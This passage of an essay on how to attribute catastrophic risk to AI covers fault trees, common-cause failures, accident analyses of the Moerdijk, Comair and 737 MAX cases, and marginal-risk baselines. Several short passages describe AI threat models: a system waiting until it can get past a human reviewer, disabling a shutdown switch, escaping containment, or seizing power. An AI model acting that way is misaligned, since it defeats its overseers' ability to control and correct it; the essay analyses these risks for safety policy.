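The committee's third complaint was that nobody knew how the thresholds, which varied between plants, related to the frequency of core damage. One rule put a component in the "high" category if its Fussell-Vesely score was above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth was above 2, or if either score passed a higher limit (0.1 and 100 respectively). The single reviewer counts as "high" under that rule. If better training made the reviewer ten times more reliable, the Fussell-Vesely score would fall to 0.001 and the reviewer would drop out of the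 category, although losing the reviewer would still multiply the risk by eleven. A plant that relaxed its standards for everything outside the category would then be relaxing them for a barrier because the barrier had improved.

The committee thought regulators make the best decisions by estimating how each option would change the total, such as the frequency of core damage. It accepted importance measures where that calculation is difficult, but still wanted the expert panel that made the final classification to see the results of alternative methods. Some plant operators had already stopped using importance measures and started instead from the combinations of equipment that would keep the plant safe.

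This advice suits AI policy well. A regulator with a model it trusts can choose between a compulsory wait and a ban by comparing the war risk under each, and AI's score of 0.7 adds nothing to that comparison. However, such a model is difficult to get.

### Checks that fail together

Multiplying probabilities under an AND gate is safe only if each one takes account of the others. Two checks that each fail 1 time in 100 will both fail 1 time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. If a tenth of each check's failures come from a shared cause, that cause alone makes both fail 1 time in 1,000, and coincidences among the remaining failures add less than a tenth of that.

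Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In AI systems, a likely source is two safeguards that rely on the same model. A company might use one system to screen requests and another to review outputs, and buy both from suppliers who built them on the same model. A request that gets past one may also get past the other. The figure would stay at about 1 in 1,000 even if the company added a third check built on that model, or made each check ten times better at avoiding its own separate failures. To lower it much, the company would need a check that fails for different reasons.

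To include this in a fault tree, the analyst adds the shared failure as a separate event, which creates a new, shorter route. The shared failure could also change the conclusions about the joint route. The compulsory wait works by giving a colleague time to catch the officer's mistake. But if both are reading the same AI system's summary of the sensor data, and the summary is wrong, another fifteen minutes may make no difference.

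Such dependence is harder to estimate than to identify. Rausand notes that the usual definition of Birnbaum's measure does not apply when components depend on each other, though analysts sometimes still use the difference R₁ − R₀. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) suggests copulas, functions that describe how uncertain quantities vary together, but notes that they are advanced and that choosing the right one can be difficult. The number of possible links also grows quickly with the size of the model. Jackson and colleagues count ten pairs of quantities that might be correlated in a model with five quantities, and forty-five in a model with ten.

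### Fault trees for AI catastrophe

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) applied fault trees to AI when the danger was still largely theoretical. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than people in every respect. The tree joins six conditions with AND, so preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. Superintelligence must be possible, somebody must build an AI that improves itself into one, and containment must fail. People must also fail to give it safe goals, it must not develop safe goals by itself, and it must not be deterred from acting on unsafe ones.

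Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought too many of them were highly uncertain. They were also unsure about some of the logic, and labelled two gates "AND/OR?". One of these covers four kinds of safety measure that designers might build in before an AI starts to improve itself. Under AND, the precautions fail only if all four measures fail, and under OR, one failure is enough. If each measure independently had a 50% chance of failing, the precautions would fail 6% of the time under AND and 94% under OR. In this example, settling which gate is right matters more than refining the individual probabilities.

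The choice of top event also limits this tree's use for attribution. Every route in it involves a superintelligence, so AI's attributable fraction is 100% by construction. To compare AI with crises and human error, an assessor has to make the disaster itself the top event, whatever its cause, and include the routes without AI.

More recent work tries to supply numbers, though Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, avoid exact probabilities because they think these would give false precision to events that have never happened. Assessors instead place each scenario in a band of likelihood and in one of six bands of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. They trace causes forwards from a system's abilities, knowledge and access, and backwards from possible harms, then record their assumptions in a workbook. Their evidence comes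 from tests of the system, inspection of its workings, comparable cases and their own judgement. When assessors disagree, the procedure favours the highest reasonable estimate, so the results will tend towards caution.

Wisakanto and colleagues also ask assessors to consider harms that arise when an AI system does its job well. In the joint route, the decision-support system worked exactly as its makers intended, so an engineer who listed only malfunctions would have left that route out of the tree.

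Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, aim for numerical estimates, such as the probability that annual damage from cyberattacks exceeds some sum. They break the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the damage if it does. They estimate these first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then for attackers with an AI model of a given ability.

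In an invented example, 100 groups each make two attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. Suppose AI raises this to 120 groups, three attempts each and an 8% success rate. The damage rises to $28.8 million, of which AI accounts for $18.8 million, or 65%. AI makes several steps somewhat easier, so no single event in the model represents its contribution. The assessor therefore can't find AI's share by picking out the routes that contain it, as the Fussell-Vesely measure does, and has to run the whole model twice, once with AI and once without.

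The estimates with AI depend on a series of judgements. Murray and colleagues take benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and rank the tasks by difficulty. They then ask experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a given step if it used a model that could do every task up to a certain difficulty. The experts answer separately, discuss their answers and answer again, giving a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in the range. Because few people know both AI and the relevant danger, the researchers also try using language models as experts. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws values at random from these ranges many times to produce a range for the total.

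Murray and colleagues tested whether human reviewers would notice bad figures. They sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with the reasons for each. They had falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons, and the expert objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it was one person in a field with plenty of history. A reviewer of the probabilities in the joint route would have far less experience to go on.

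Splitting a scenario into more steps makes each one easier to estimate, but Murray and colleagues point out that experts may imagine different mechanisms for different steps, so that the combined estimate describes no coherent scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues include less detail so that they can cover more kinds of danger.

The method has gone furthest in cybersecurity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to a range of attacks, taking the steps from a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. According to Jackson and colleagues, AI helped across the types of attack, but in different ways. In some it gave attackers new abilities, and in others it let them attack more often or let less skilled people take part.

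*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six dangers, including biological weapons and both sudden and gradual loss of control, to show where someone could intervene. It doesn't assign probabilities to these steps, but the maps are still useful because they show where safeguards are missing.

Some modellers join a fault tree to an event tree in a diagram called a bow-tie. The event in the middle might be losing control of an advanced AI. The threats that could lead to it are on the left, each with barriers meant to stop it, and the possible consequences are on the right, with barriers meant to limit them. The modeller multiplies the probability of each threat by the chance that all its barriers fail, then adds up the results. For AI, most of these inputs have to come from expert opinion, because nobody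 has records of how often a shutdown switch works against a system that is trying to disable it.

The output of a bow-tie can look more certain than it is. If a simulation draws each uncertain input independently, high values for some threats tend to cancel low values for others, and the total falls within a narrow range. But if the experts are all too optimistic for the same reason, their errors don't cancel. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* mentions one bias that experts may share, which is giving too much weight to a recent and widely reported failure. The paper recommends Bayesian methods, which treat an expert's probability as a starting belief and revise it as evidence arrives, so how much they help depends on how much evidence there is.

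Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on which kind of model suits which AI risk. They also describe problems with every source of data. Benchmarks show whether an AI system has an ability, but are much poorer guides to how often people will use it to cause harm. Incident reports often lack detail, and the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI played a part. As attackers start to use AI routinely, it will also get harder to find out what they could have done without it.

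### Feedback loops, changing systems and missing routes

Karanta notes that standard fault trees are static, that each variable is either true or false, and that each tree has one top event. In the worked example, decision time is either shortened or not, although a system that leaves officers ten minutes is surely less dangerous than one that leaves them five.

The tree also uses a fixed probability of a crisis, although military AI may make crises more common. Scrapping the decision-support system would remove the joint route. If it also cut the chance of a crisis from 10% to 8%, the no-AI route would shrink from 3 to 2.4 in 1,000, and the total benefit would be 5.6 in 1,000 instead of 5. An analyst can add that single link by hand, but a loop is harder to model. For example, more crises may lead the state to rely more on its AI system, which leads to more crises.

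Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each event depends on others, handle one-way links well, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the standard kind cannot contain loops without extensions. The dynamic flowgraph methodology, which Karanta studies, can contain loops because it follows the system through a series of time steps. However, sequences leading to failure may be of any length, and Karanta found no formal method for deciding how many steps are enough. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their own method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market. Some of the political effects of an AI arms race would probably be risks of this kind.

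AI systems also change faster than most machinery. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They add that an AI, unlike a valve, can find new ways to fail that no diagram contains. This undermines the barrier example above, which multiplied a 1 in 100 chance of an attempt by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reviewer would fail, as if the two were unrelated. An AI system acting against its operators might wait until it had found a way past the reviewer. In the worst case, every attempt would succeed and the barrier would give no protection, however well it had worked against accidents.

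Murray and colleagues partly allow for change by linking their estimates to benchmark scores, so an assessor can update the risk when a more capable model appears. But once models can do the benchmark's hardest task, better models no longer get higher scores, and the experts have to start again with a new test.

Missing routes may be the most serious problem, since nobody can list every way that a war might start. Leaving out a route affects some outputs much more than others. In the worked example, omitting the no-AI route would raise AI's Fussell-Vesely score from 0.7 to 1, while omitting the joint route instead would lower it to 0.4. But a compulsory wait that worked perfectly would cut the total risk by 5 in 1,000 whether or not the tree included the no-AI route. An incomplete model can therefore give the right benefit for a measure but the wrong share for AI, which is a good reason to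 follow the reactor committee and report changes in total risk.

That protection fails if the missing route is one that the measure would affect. For example, a wait before launching might lead an enemy to strike first, believing the other side could not respond in time. A tree without that route would overstate the benefit of waiting. Forward-looking methods such as event trees help because an analyst can start from the new rule and ask what each side might do next.

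A fault tree also needs a definite top event, and some outcomes that worry AI researchers are not definite events. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could gradually and permanently lose control over their future without any single catastrophe. An analyst could pick an arbitrary point in that process and draw a tree for it, but there might be no moment at which a barrier failed.

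## Explaining the whole system without dividing responsibility

Analysts mostly build fault trees out of failures, but some disasters involve hardly any. In June 2014, workers at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, were restarting a reactor after maintenance. They warmed it with liquid ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and produced gas. An automatic system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, points out that all the safety devices worked as designed until the pressure burst the vessel.

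Leveson and many other accident researchers think it is a badly posed question to ask what share of an accident was due to one part of a system, such as the automatic system in this explosion. They see safety as an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and depends on how the parts interact. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson compares an accident to a fire, which needs a source of ignition, fuel and oxygen, and nobody tries to work out what percentage of a fire is due to oxygen.

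The joint route in the worked example fits this description, because its risk comes from the combination of causes. Epidemiologists such as Rothman and Greenland also refuse to divide an interaction's risk among its causes, but they still calculate what removing one cause would do. Accident researchers usually skip that calculation and ask why an organisation let the combination arise, and what would stop it from arising again.

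### From layers of defence to control

The British psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice, such as an alarm or a check by a second person, has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are errors by the people doing the work at the time. Others are latent conditions, such as poor training or bad design, which managers and designers may have created years earlier. In the joint route, the second officer's check is a slice, and the people who bought the faster AI system made a hole in it.

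Reason's Swiss cheese model moved attention from the last person to act towards the people who had weakened the defences. But it can also suggest that the defences are separate, when one decision may weaken several at once. According to Leveson, poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined many protective measures at the Bhopal chemical plant in India. Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) discusses the Swiss cheese model alongside older models in which accidents are chains of events or rows of falling dominoes.

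The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen mapped decisions at every level, from government and regulators through company managers to shop-floor workers. Investigators use his map, called an AcciMap, to link, for example, a budget cut in a ministry to a missed inspection in a factory. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2018) describes a team that tried several methods on the Moerdijk explosion and chose AcciMap to include as many levels as possible.

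Rasmussen also argued that many inquiries end with the operator because investigators trace events backwards and find it hard to continue the trace "through" a human being. They can follow a broken valve back to whoever maintained it, but they often stop when they reach a bad decision.

Leveson argues that Rasmussen's map covers only the operation of a system and treats its design and manufacture as inputs. This would be a serious gap for AI, because developers make many of the relevant decisions, such as how much to test a model, before any user sees it.

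Her own model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control, though it includes chains of failures as one kind of accident. Every system has limits it must stay within, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and accidents happen when its controllers don't enforce them well enough. A controller may be a person, a piece of software, a company or a regulator. Each one acts on a process model, its picture of what is going on, which it updates through feedback. Accidents often happen when that picture is wrong, as in the nuclear example, where the officer mistook an exercise for an attack.

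Leveson sorts causes into three levels and applies them to Moerdijk. The lowest level is what happened: the reaction, the gas and the rising pressure. The next is who or what brought those events about. The operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot, but they had no training in starting up the plant, and nobody had given them a reading of how fast the temperature was rising.

The highest level covers why those conditions existed. Scientists had originally shown that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the test. Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell sites. The operators had written their own start-up instructions without the experience to do so. Inspectors mainly checked that Shell had the right documents. Leveson thinks that fixing problems at this level prevents the most accidents, since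 the same weaknesses recur across an organisation or an industry.

She also rejects the usual definition of risk as the probability and severity of failures. In STAMP, risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the limits. She objects that conventional methods treat people and software as if they failed randomly and independently, because the mathematics would otherwise be unmanageable. Software rarely fails that way. It usually does what its developers intended, in a situation they had not thought through.

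### One crash through the CAST steps

Investigators apply STAMP through a procedure called CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* demonstrates it on Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot and human factors expert, did the analysis.

The analyst first names the hazard and the limit that somebody should have enforced. Here the hazard was aircraft using the wrong runway, which the airport, airline and regulators should together have prevented. The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who was supposed to control whom and how information was supposed to come back.

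The analysis next covers the physical accident. The crew took off from runway 26 instead of runway 22, and runway 26 was too short for the aircraft. The aircraft had no mechanical failure.

From there the analyst works upwards through the controllers, listing each one's responsibilities, what it did or failed to do, what it believed at the time, and the circumstances that made its behaviour seem reasonable. The table gives a selection from Nelson's analysis.

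| Controller | Unsafe action | Belief behind it | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | Did not check the runway heading against the compass | They were on runway 22 | Darkness, fatigue, an out-of-date chart |
| Comair | Left local notices about the airport out of the crew's flight papers | Crews would hear them in the airport's recorded broadcast | Bankruptcy |
| Chart maker | Did not check its data software thoroughly | The software always flagged changes for review | It was the airlines' preferred supplier |
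| Airport | Changed a taxiway with only minimal signs | Following federal guidelines was enough | It had passed its last three federal inspections |
| Tower controller | Cleared the flight for take-off while it waited at the wrong runway | The aircraft was at runway 22 | Alone on duty, doing two jobs, short of sleep |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Required better taxiway markings at only 15% of airline airports | Smaller airports did not need them | Funding battles with Congress |

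The third step is to look for what connects the rows. The airport had no way to hear from pilots who found its layout confusing, and the chart maker had poor channels for reports of mistakes. When such feedback is missing, each organisation can go on believing that someone else has dealt with the problem.

The last step is to recommend changes. Many follow directly from the table, such as putting local notices in the flight papers and staffing the tower with two people. These recommendations don't require deciding what share of the cause to assign to the crew.

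The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the same crash and listed fewer causes. It found the probable cause was the crew's failure to use the available cues to work out where they were and to check that they were on the right runway. It added two contributing factors, the crew's irrelevant conversation while taxiing and the FAA's failure to require a specific clearance for every runway crossing. It did not list the airline, the chart maker or the airport.

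Leveson would see hindsight bias in an explanation like that. After an accident, it is easy to pick out the one cue that mattered and say somebody should have noticed it. She wants investigators to assume people were trying to do their jobs well, and to ask why their actions made sense to them.

### Contributing factors and probable cause

Most countries investigate air accidents under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a set of standards issued by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO. The sole purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. One practical reason is that people who expect to be blamed tend to accuse others and hide information, as Leveson notes.

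Investigators working under Annex 13 therefore usually list contributing factors. World of Aviation (2019) reproduces an Indonesian report's definition of a contributing factor as an action, omission, event or condition whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

This is a looser standard than the but-for test. An investigator only has to show that the accident would have been less likely without the factor, not that it would have been avoided. In the joint route, the AI system would count as a contributing factor even if nobody could show that fifteen more minutes would have prevented the catastrophe. It would also count in a war that might well have happened anyway. The standard is close to Ord's idea of a risk factor, applied to a single past event.

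US law, by contrast, requires the NTSB to determine the cause or probable cause of each accident it investigates. The board often names several events as the probable cause, but the format still ranks what the board regards as the cause above what merely contributed. The law also keeps the board's report out of lawsuits for damages, so a probable cause is not officially a finding of blame, although people often read it as one.

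### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Investigations of two crashes that killed 346 people used both approaches. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with an automatic system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS was conventional automation that followed fixed rules, but it raises the same questions as an AI system would because it acted on incorrect information and people had little time to correct it.

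The country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation. Indonesia was responsible for the Lion Air inquiry and Australia appointed a representative to it, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's notice *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in chronological order and stated that the order did not show how much each had contributed. Several concern the design, including wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond to malfunctions, MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, and manuals that gave pilots no guidance about MCAS. Others concern maintenance, such as a replacement sensor that a repairer had miscalibrated. The last is that the crew struggled to manage repeated nose-down commands and many alerts at once, which the investigators linked to both the difficulty of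 the situation and weaknesses that had already shown up in training.

News organisations ranked the factors anyway, because readers want a ranking and someone else will provide one if investigators don't. DW's headline, *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019), uses the word "blames" and names only one kind of factor, although the article also describes training and mechanical problems. Karmini and Mason (2019), in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, named three. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, described Boeing as the catalyst but noted that the crash would not have happened without the other factors.

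In December 2022 Ethiopia's investigators concluded that the most probable cause of the crash was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by wrong sensor data. The NTSB, which had taken part because the aircraft was American-made, agreed that MCAS had played a role but publicly objected that the Ethiopians had paid too little attention to the crew. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the board's view that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have let the pilots recover the aircraft.

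Ethiopian investigators left the NTSB's comments out of their final report, so the board took the unusual step of publishing them itself (NTSB, 2022). It then raised further concerns about several individual findings (NTSB, 2023), and its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the Ethiopians had made errors (*NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report*, The Jakarta Post, 2023). France's air accident bureau, the BEA, also criticised the report (Thomas, *US NTSB Criticizes Ethiopian MAX report*, 2023).

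The two sides' conclusions about the crew are compatible. If the NTSB is right that correct handling would have saved the aircraft, both the nose-down commands and the crew's handling pass the but-for test, and the two sides disagree about which to emphasise. Ethiopian Airlines belongs to the Ethiopian state and Boeing is American, so each government had something to lose, though this does not show that either team was biased.

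An analyst using CAST would ask why the correct handling was so difficult. Aviation Week reports that few pilots knew about MCAS before the Lion Air crash. Afterwards, regulators in many countries, including Ethiopia, ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for dealing with unexpected nose-down movements, but did not require formal training. The Ethiopian crew may therefore have had the procedure but never practised it. This explanation includes both the design and the pilots, and it would lead the analyst to ask who decided that written instructions were enough.

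In 2019, while both investigations were still under way, NTSB staff examined the safety assessments Boeing had made during the original design. The board then issued seven recommendations to the FAA about the assumptions behind such assessments. It did not need to assign percentages of responsibility to MCAS and the crews to see that manufacturers were relying on doubtful assumptions about how pilots would react.

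### Catastrophes that build up

Some philosophers and global risk researchers think about AI catastrophe in much the same way. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event with one identifiable source, such as a superintelligent system that seizes resources to pursue its goal. An accumulative catastrophe results from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

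Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a story set in 2040. AI-generated disinformation has ruined public debate, household devices are open to hackers, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, riots spread, distrust makes it hard to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

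Each method gives an odd answer here. An assessor who counts only direct causes might attribute everything to the attackers, if people ordered the attack. An assessor who applies the but-for test to each AI system separately could find that few of them made a difference, because society would still have been fragile with any one of them removed. If the assessor removes all the AI at once, the whole catastrophe disappears. Kasirzadeh does not claim that the story is likely, and notes that researchers still have to develop models of such feedback and test them against historical data.

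*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) breaks a similar idea into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms will make each other much worse, and the result will be severe enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A polycrisis is a set of crises that together do more damage than they would separately.

The main mechanism is that society loses its ability to respond. Inequality can weaken support for the state, repeated emergencies can exhaust hospitals and officials, wealthy people can shield themselves and so see less reason to act, and disinformation can prevent agreement about what is wrong. Each of these problems makes the others harder to fix.

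Bales also applies the argument to AI takeover, which looks like the clearest case of a catastrophe with a single cause. An AI system that failed to seize power in a healthy society might succeed in one that had already handed it control of much of the economy and could no longer agree on a response. If so, even the autonomous route in the worked example has more than one cause. That route's 2 in 1,000 probability would depend on the state of society, and a government could reduce it by strengthening institutions as well as by making AI safer.

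Bales is cautious about numbers, noting that attributing harm to separate factors risks double counting and that a factor can always be split further, for example into disinformation spread on Monday and on Tuesday. Shapley shares also depend on how factors are split. He claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to study, and deliberately concentrates on how things could go badly. AI might also help institutions cope, so his argument does not show that AI makes polycrisis more likely on balance.

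The broadest version covers every kind of global catastrophe. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, divide the sources of risk into four parts:

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An event or process that could directly lead to harm | An asteroid, nuclear weapons, advanced AI |
| Amplification | A process that makes the damage much larger than the direct impact | A ship blocks the Suez Canal and costs billions of dollars in trade |
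| Vulnerability | A property of the system that determines how bad the catastrophe will be | Dependence on a few staple crops |
| Latent risk | A danger that becomes active only under certain future conditions | Easily reached fossil fuels have run out when survivors of a collapse need them |

They criticise lists of "existential risks", including Ord's, for treating risk as only a matter of hazards. As a rule of thumb, they prefer to speak of one global catastrophic risk with many contributors. They illustrate growing vulnerability with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

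AI can appear in all four parts. A system that acts against its operators is a hazard. In the nuclear example, the shortened time for a decision is a vulnerability, since it makes a false alarm more dangerous whatever its cause. Automated trading could amplify the economic shock that followed. If armed forces forgot how to assess warnings without AI, that would be a latent risk that might do no harm until the system went down. An assessor could add up AI's four contributions, but the sum would have no clear meaning, because a vulnerability matters only if there is a hazard.

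### When nothing is ranked

A complete explanation can be useless for setting priorities, and a government with a fixed budget has to fund some changes before others. Nelson's analysis of one plane crash covers causes from the pilots to Congress, and a similar analysis of a nuclear war would include almost every institution in several countries.

CAST also has no natural stopping point, although MIT OpenCourseWare criticises conventional investigators for stopping at an arbitrary one, often when they reach a broken part or a human error. Nelson lists funding battles with Congress as a circumstance behind the FAA's decisions, and another analyst might go on to ask why Congress behaved as it did.

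Kasirzadeh also considers the related objection that accumulative risk is too complex to track or predict. She replies that simpler accounts leave out how AI really affects society, and that accepting the complexity helps people decide what to monitor. She proposes separate bodies to watch particular sectors and share warning signs, much as financial regulators do, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. The proposal is sensible, but it does not show that anyone could recognise the critical threshold before society crossed it.

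Leveson argues that analysts can rank recommendations without ranking causes. A weakness at the highest of her three levels, such as poor checking of changes, affects many possible accidents, so fixing it should come first. Some evidence suggests that her approach finds problems other methods miss. She describes a study of a fertiliser plant in which two expert teams, unaware of a past incident there, analysed the same equipment. One used HAZOP, a standard method in which engineers look for deviations from normal operation, and the other used STPA, which applies STAMP to accidents that have not happened yet. The HAZOP team generated 436 actions but missed a requirement for a valve that had contributed to a hydrogen fire. Leveson reports that the results differed mainly in what the HAZOP team had not adequately considered. However, the study covered only one plant, and Leveson developed STPA.

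Suppose the officer's mistake in the nuclear example ended in a near miss, and an inquiry applied CAST. The rule to enforce is that no state launches on one person's unchecked reading of a warning. The software worked, but it did not tell the officer that an exercise was under way. Its buyers had asked for speed, and nobody had told them that the old twenty minutes also served as a check. Commanders had never told the buyers how officers behaved in drills. Without putting a figure on AI's share of responsibility, the inquiry could reach these findings and recommend that officers be made to wait before acting, that the software receive the schedule of exercises, and that commanders report regularly to the buyers on drills.

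If the government could take only one measure, however, the inquiry would not help it choose between the wait and better diplomacy. The fault tree allowed that comparison, but with invented figures. Although real figures would be very uncertain, the government has to compare the measures somehow, even if only by intuition. Leveson defines risk by the strength of controls, which provides no common unit for comparing AI with pandemics or diplomacy.

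Measures can still be compared when causes interact. Krieger also thinks that interacting causes cannot be divided into shares, but recommends estimating what a particular change would do.

Spreading the explanation across a whole system can also shield the people responsible. If a company skips safety tests and its product helps to cause a disaster, blaming the "sociotechnical system" draws attention away from the company's decision. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that a focus on systems can hide human agency and the fact that some parts of the world create far more risk than others. They point out that 78 fossil fuel producers account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, that only nine states have nuclear weapons, and that a handful of companies lead the race to develop AI. They also argue that incentives reward these actors for creating risk, so replacing one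 company with another might change little. They want governments to restrain the actors and change the incentives.

CAST deals with part of this worry, because the analyst has to name each controller, its responsibilities and what it did wrong. The chart maker and the airport are far easier to see in the Comair table than in the NTSB's probable cause. But Leveson calls blame "the enemy of safety" and leaves it to the courts, which need their own evidence. In the United States, the NTSB's report can't be used in lawsuits for damages, so the families of crash victims have to establish much of the same history again.

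## What AI is compared with when its effect is measured

If the state in the nuclear example had not bought its AI decision-support system, its officers would still have needed some way to sort warnings. The state might have kept its older software, bought a rival company's AI, or bought the same system a few years later. An assessor could measure AI's effect against any of these comparison worlds, which are imagined situations without AI or with something in its place. AI's 70% in the worked example was measured against a world with no AI at all.

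Suppose the older software would have shortened decisions half as often as the AI and could never have acted against its operators. Suppose the rival's AI would have shortened decisions just as often but been half as likely to act against its operators. And suppose adopting the same AI halfway through the period would have halved the risk on both AI routes.

| Comparison world | Risk left, per 1,000 | AI's part of the 10 |
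|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 3 | 70% |
| Older software | 5.5 | 45% |
| The next-best AI | 9 | 10% |
| The same AI, adopted halfway through | 6.5 | 35% |

All four figures are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. A government considering a ban on military AI needs the 70%, and one considering a delay needs the 35% (or more, if the extra time would also let officers practise). The 10% is useful to a buyer choosing between two suppliers, but it greatly understates AI's whole contribution because the rival's system is nearly as dangerous.

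AI involvement is also usually a matter of degree. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests modelling a scenario with no AI, with AI in some of its steps, and with AI in every step where it is feasible. *MARIA* (2025) recommends comparing an AI system with the process it replaces, because organisations often do not know how many mistakes either one makes in absolute terms.

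### The dispute over marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond some baseline. The idea became prominent in arguments about open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examines how much these models add to the risk of misuse beyond that from closed models and older technology such as web search. It surveys seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and cyberattacks, and finds that most past studies had not clearly measured the added risk.

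The case for measuring marginal risk is that withholding a model protects nobody if a scammer can already do the same thing with a search engine. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call the approach generally sensible and note that a difference in risk is easier to measure than the total risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favors it for dangers that AI makes worse, but recommends stating the increase in absolute numbers, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

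People disagree more about whether the baseline should include other AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers used a post-AI baseline to compare the company's open model with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

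A post-AI baseline rises with every release. Suppose a regulator lets each new model add up to 10% to the risk from the most dangerous model then available. After ten releases the risk could be 2.6 times what it was, even though every model passed. If the regulator had kept the original baseline, a second 10% increase would have failed. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* says these increases multiply with the number of developers, so ten companies that each add 1% a month add about 10% a month between them. The rise is permanent for open models, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A company can withdraw a closed model, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out.

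A company might still argue that weakening its safeguards does no harm once a rival has released an equally capable model without any. According to Williams and colleagues, this assumes that an attacker knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. They doubt all three assumptions, especially the last. The argument is even weaker for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of people using an unsafe model.

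The assumption that one AI would take another's place fails most clearly for systems that might escape human control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of two such independent models escapes is nearly 2%. The 10% in the table therefore holds only if the rival's system would have taken the AI's place. Murray and colleagues note that loss-of-control scenarios have no ordinary baseline, since a world without AI has no AI to lose control of. In these scenarios, the marginal risk from AI is the same as the total risk.

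A regulator can ask for both figures. The comparison with existing models helps decide whether holding back one release would protect anyone, and the comparison with a fixed date shows whether the total is climbing. The baseline can also move after a release, because users can train an open model further and remove its protections. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends that developers repeat the comparison after certain triggers, and finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline.

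### Trials of people with and without a model

Researchers can measure part of marginal risk directly with an uplift study, in which they give some people a model, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups perform a task. If they assign people at random, any large difference is probably due to the model.

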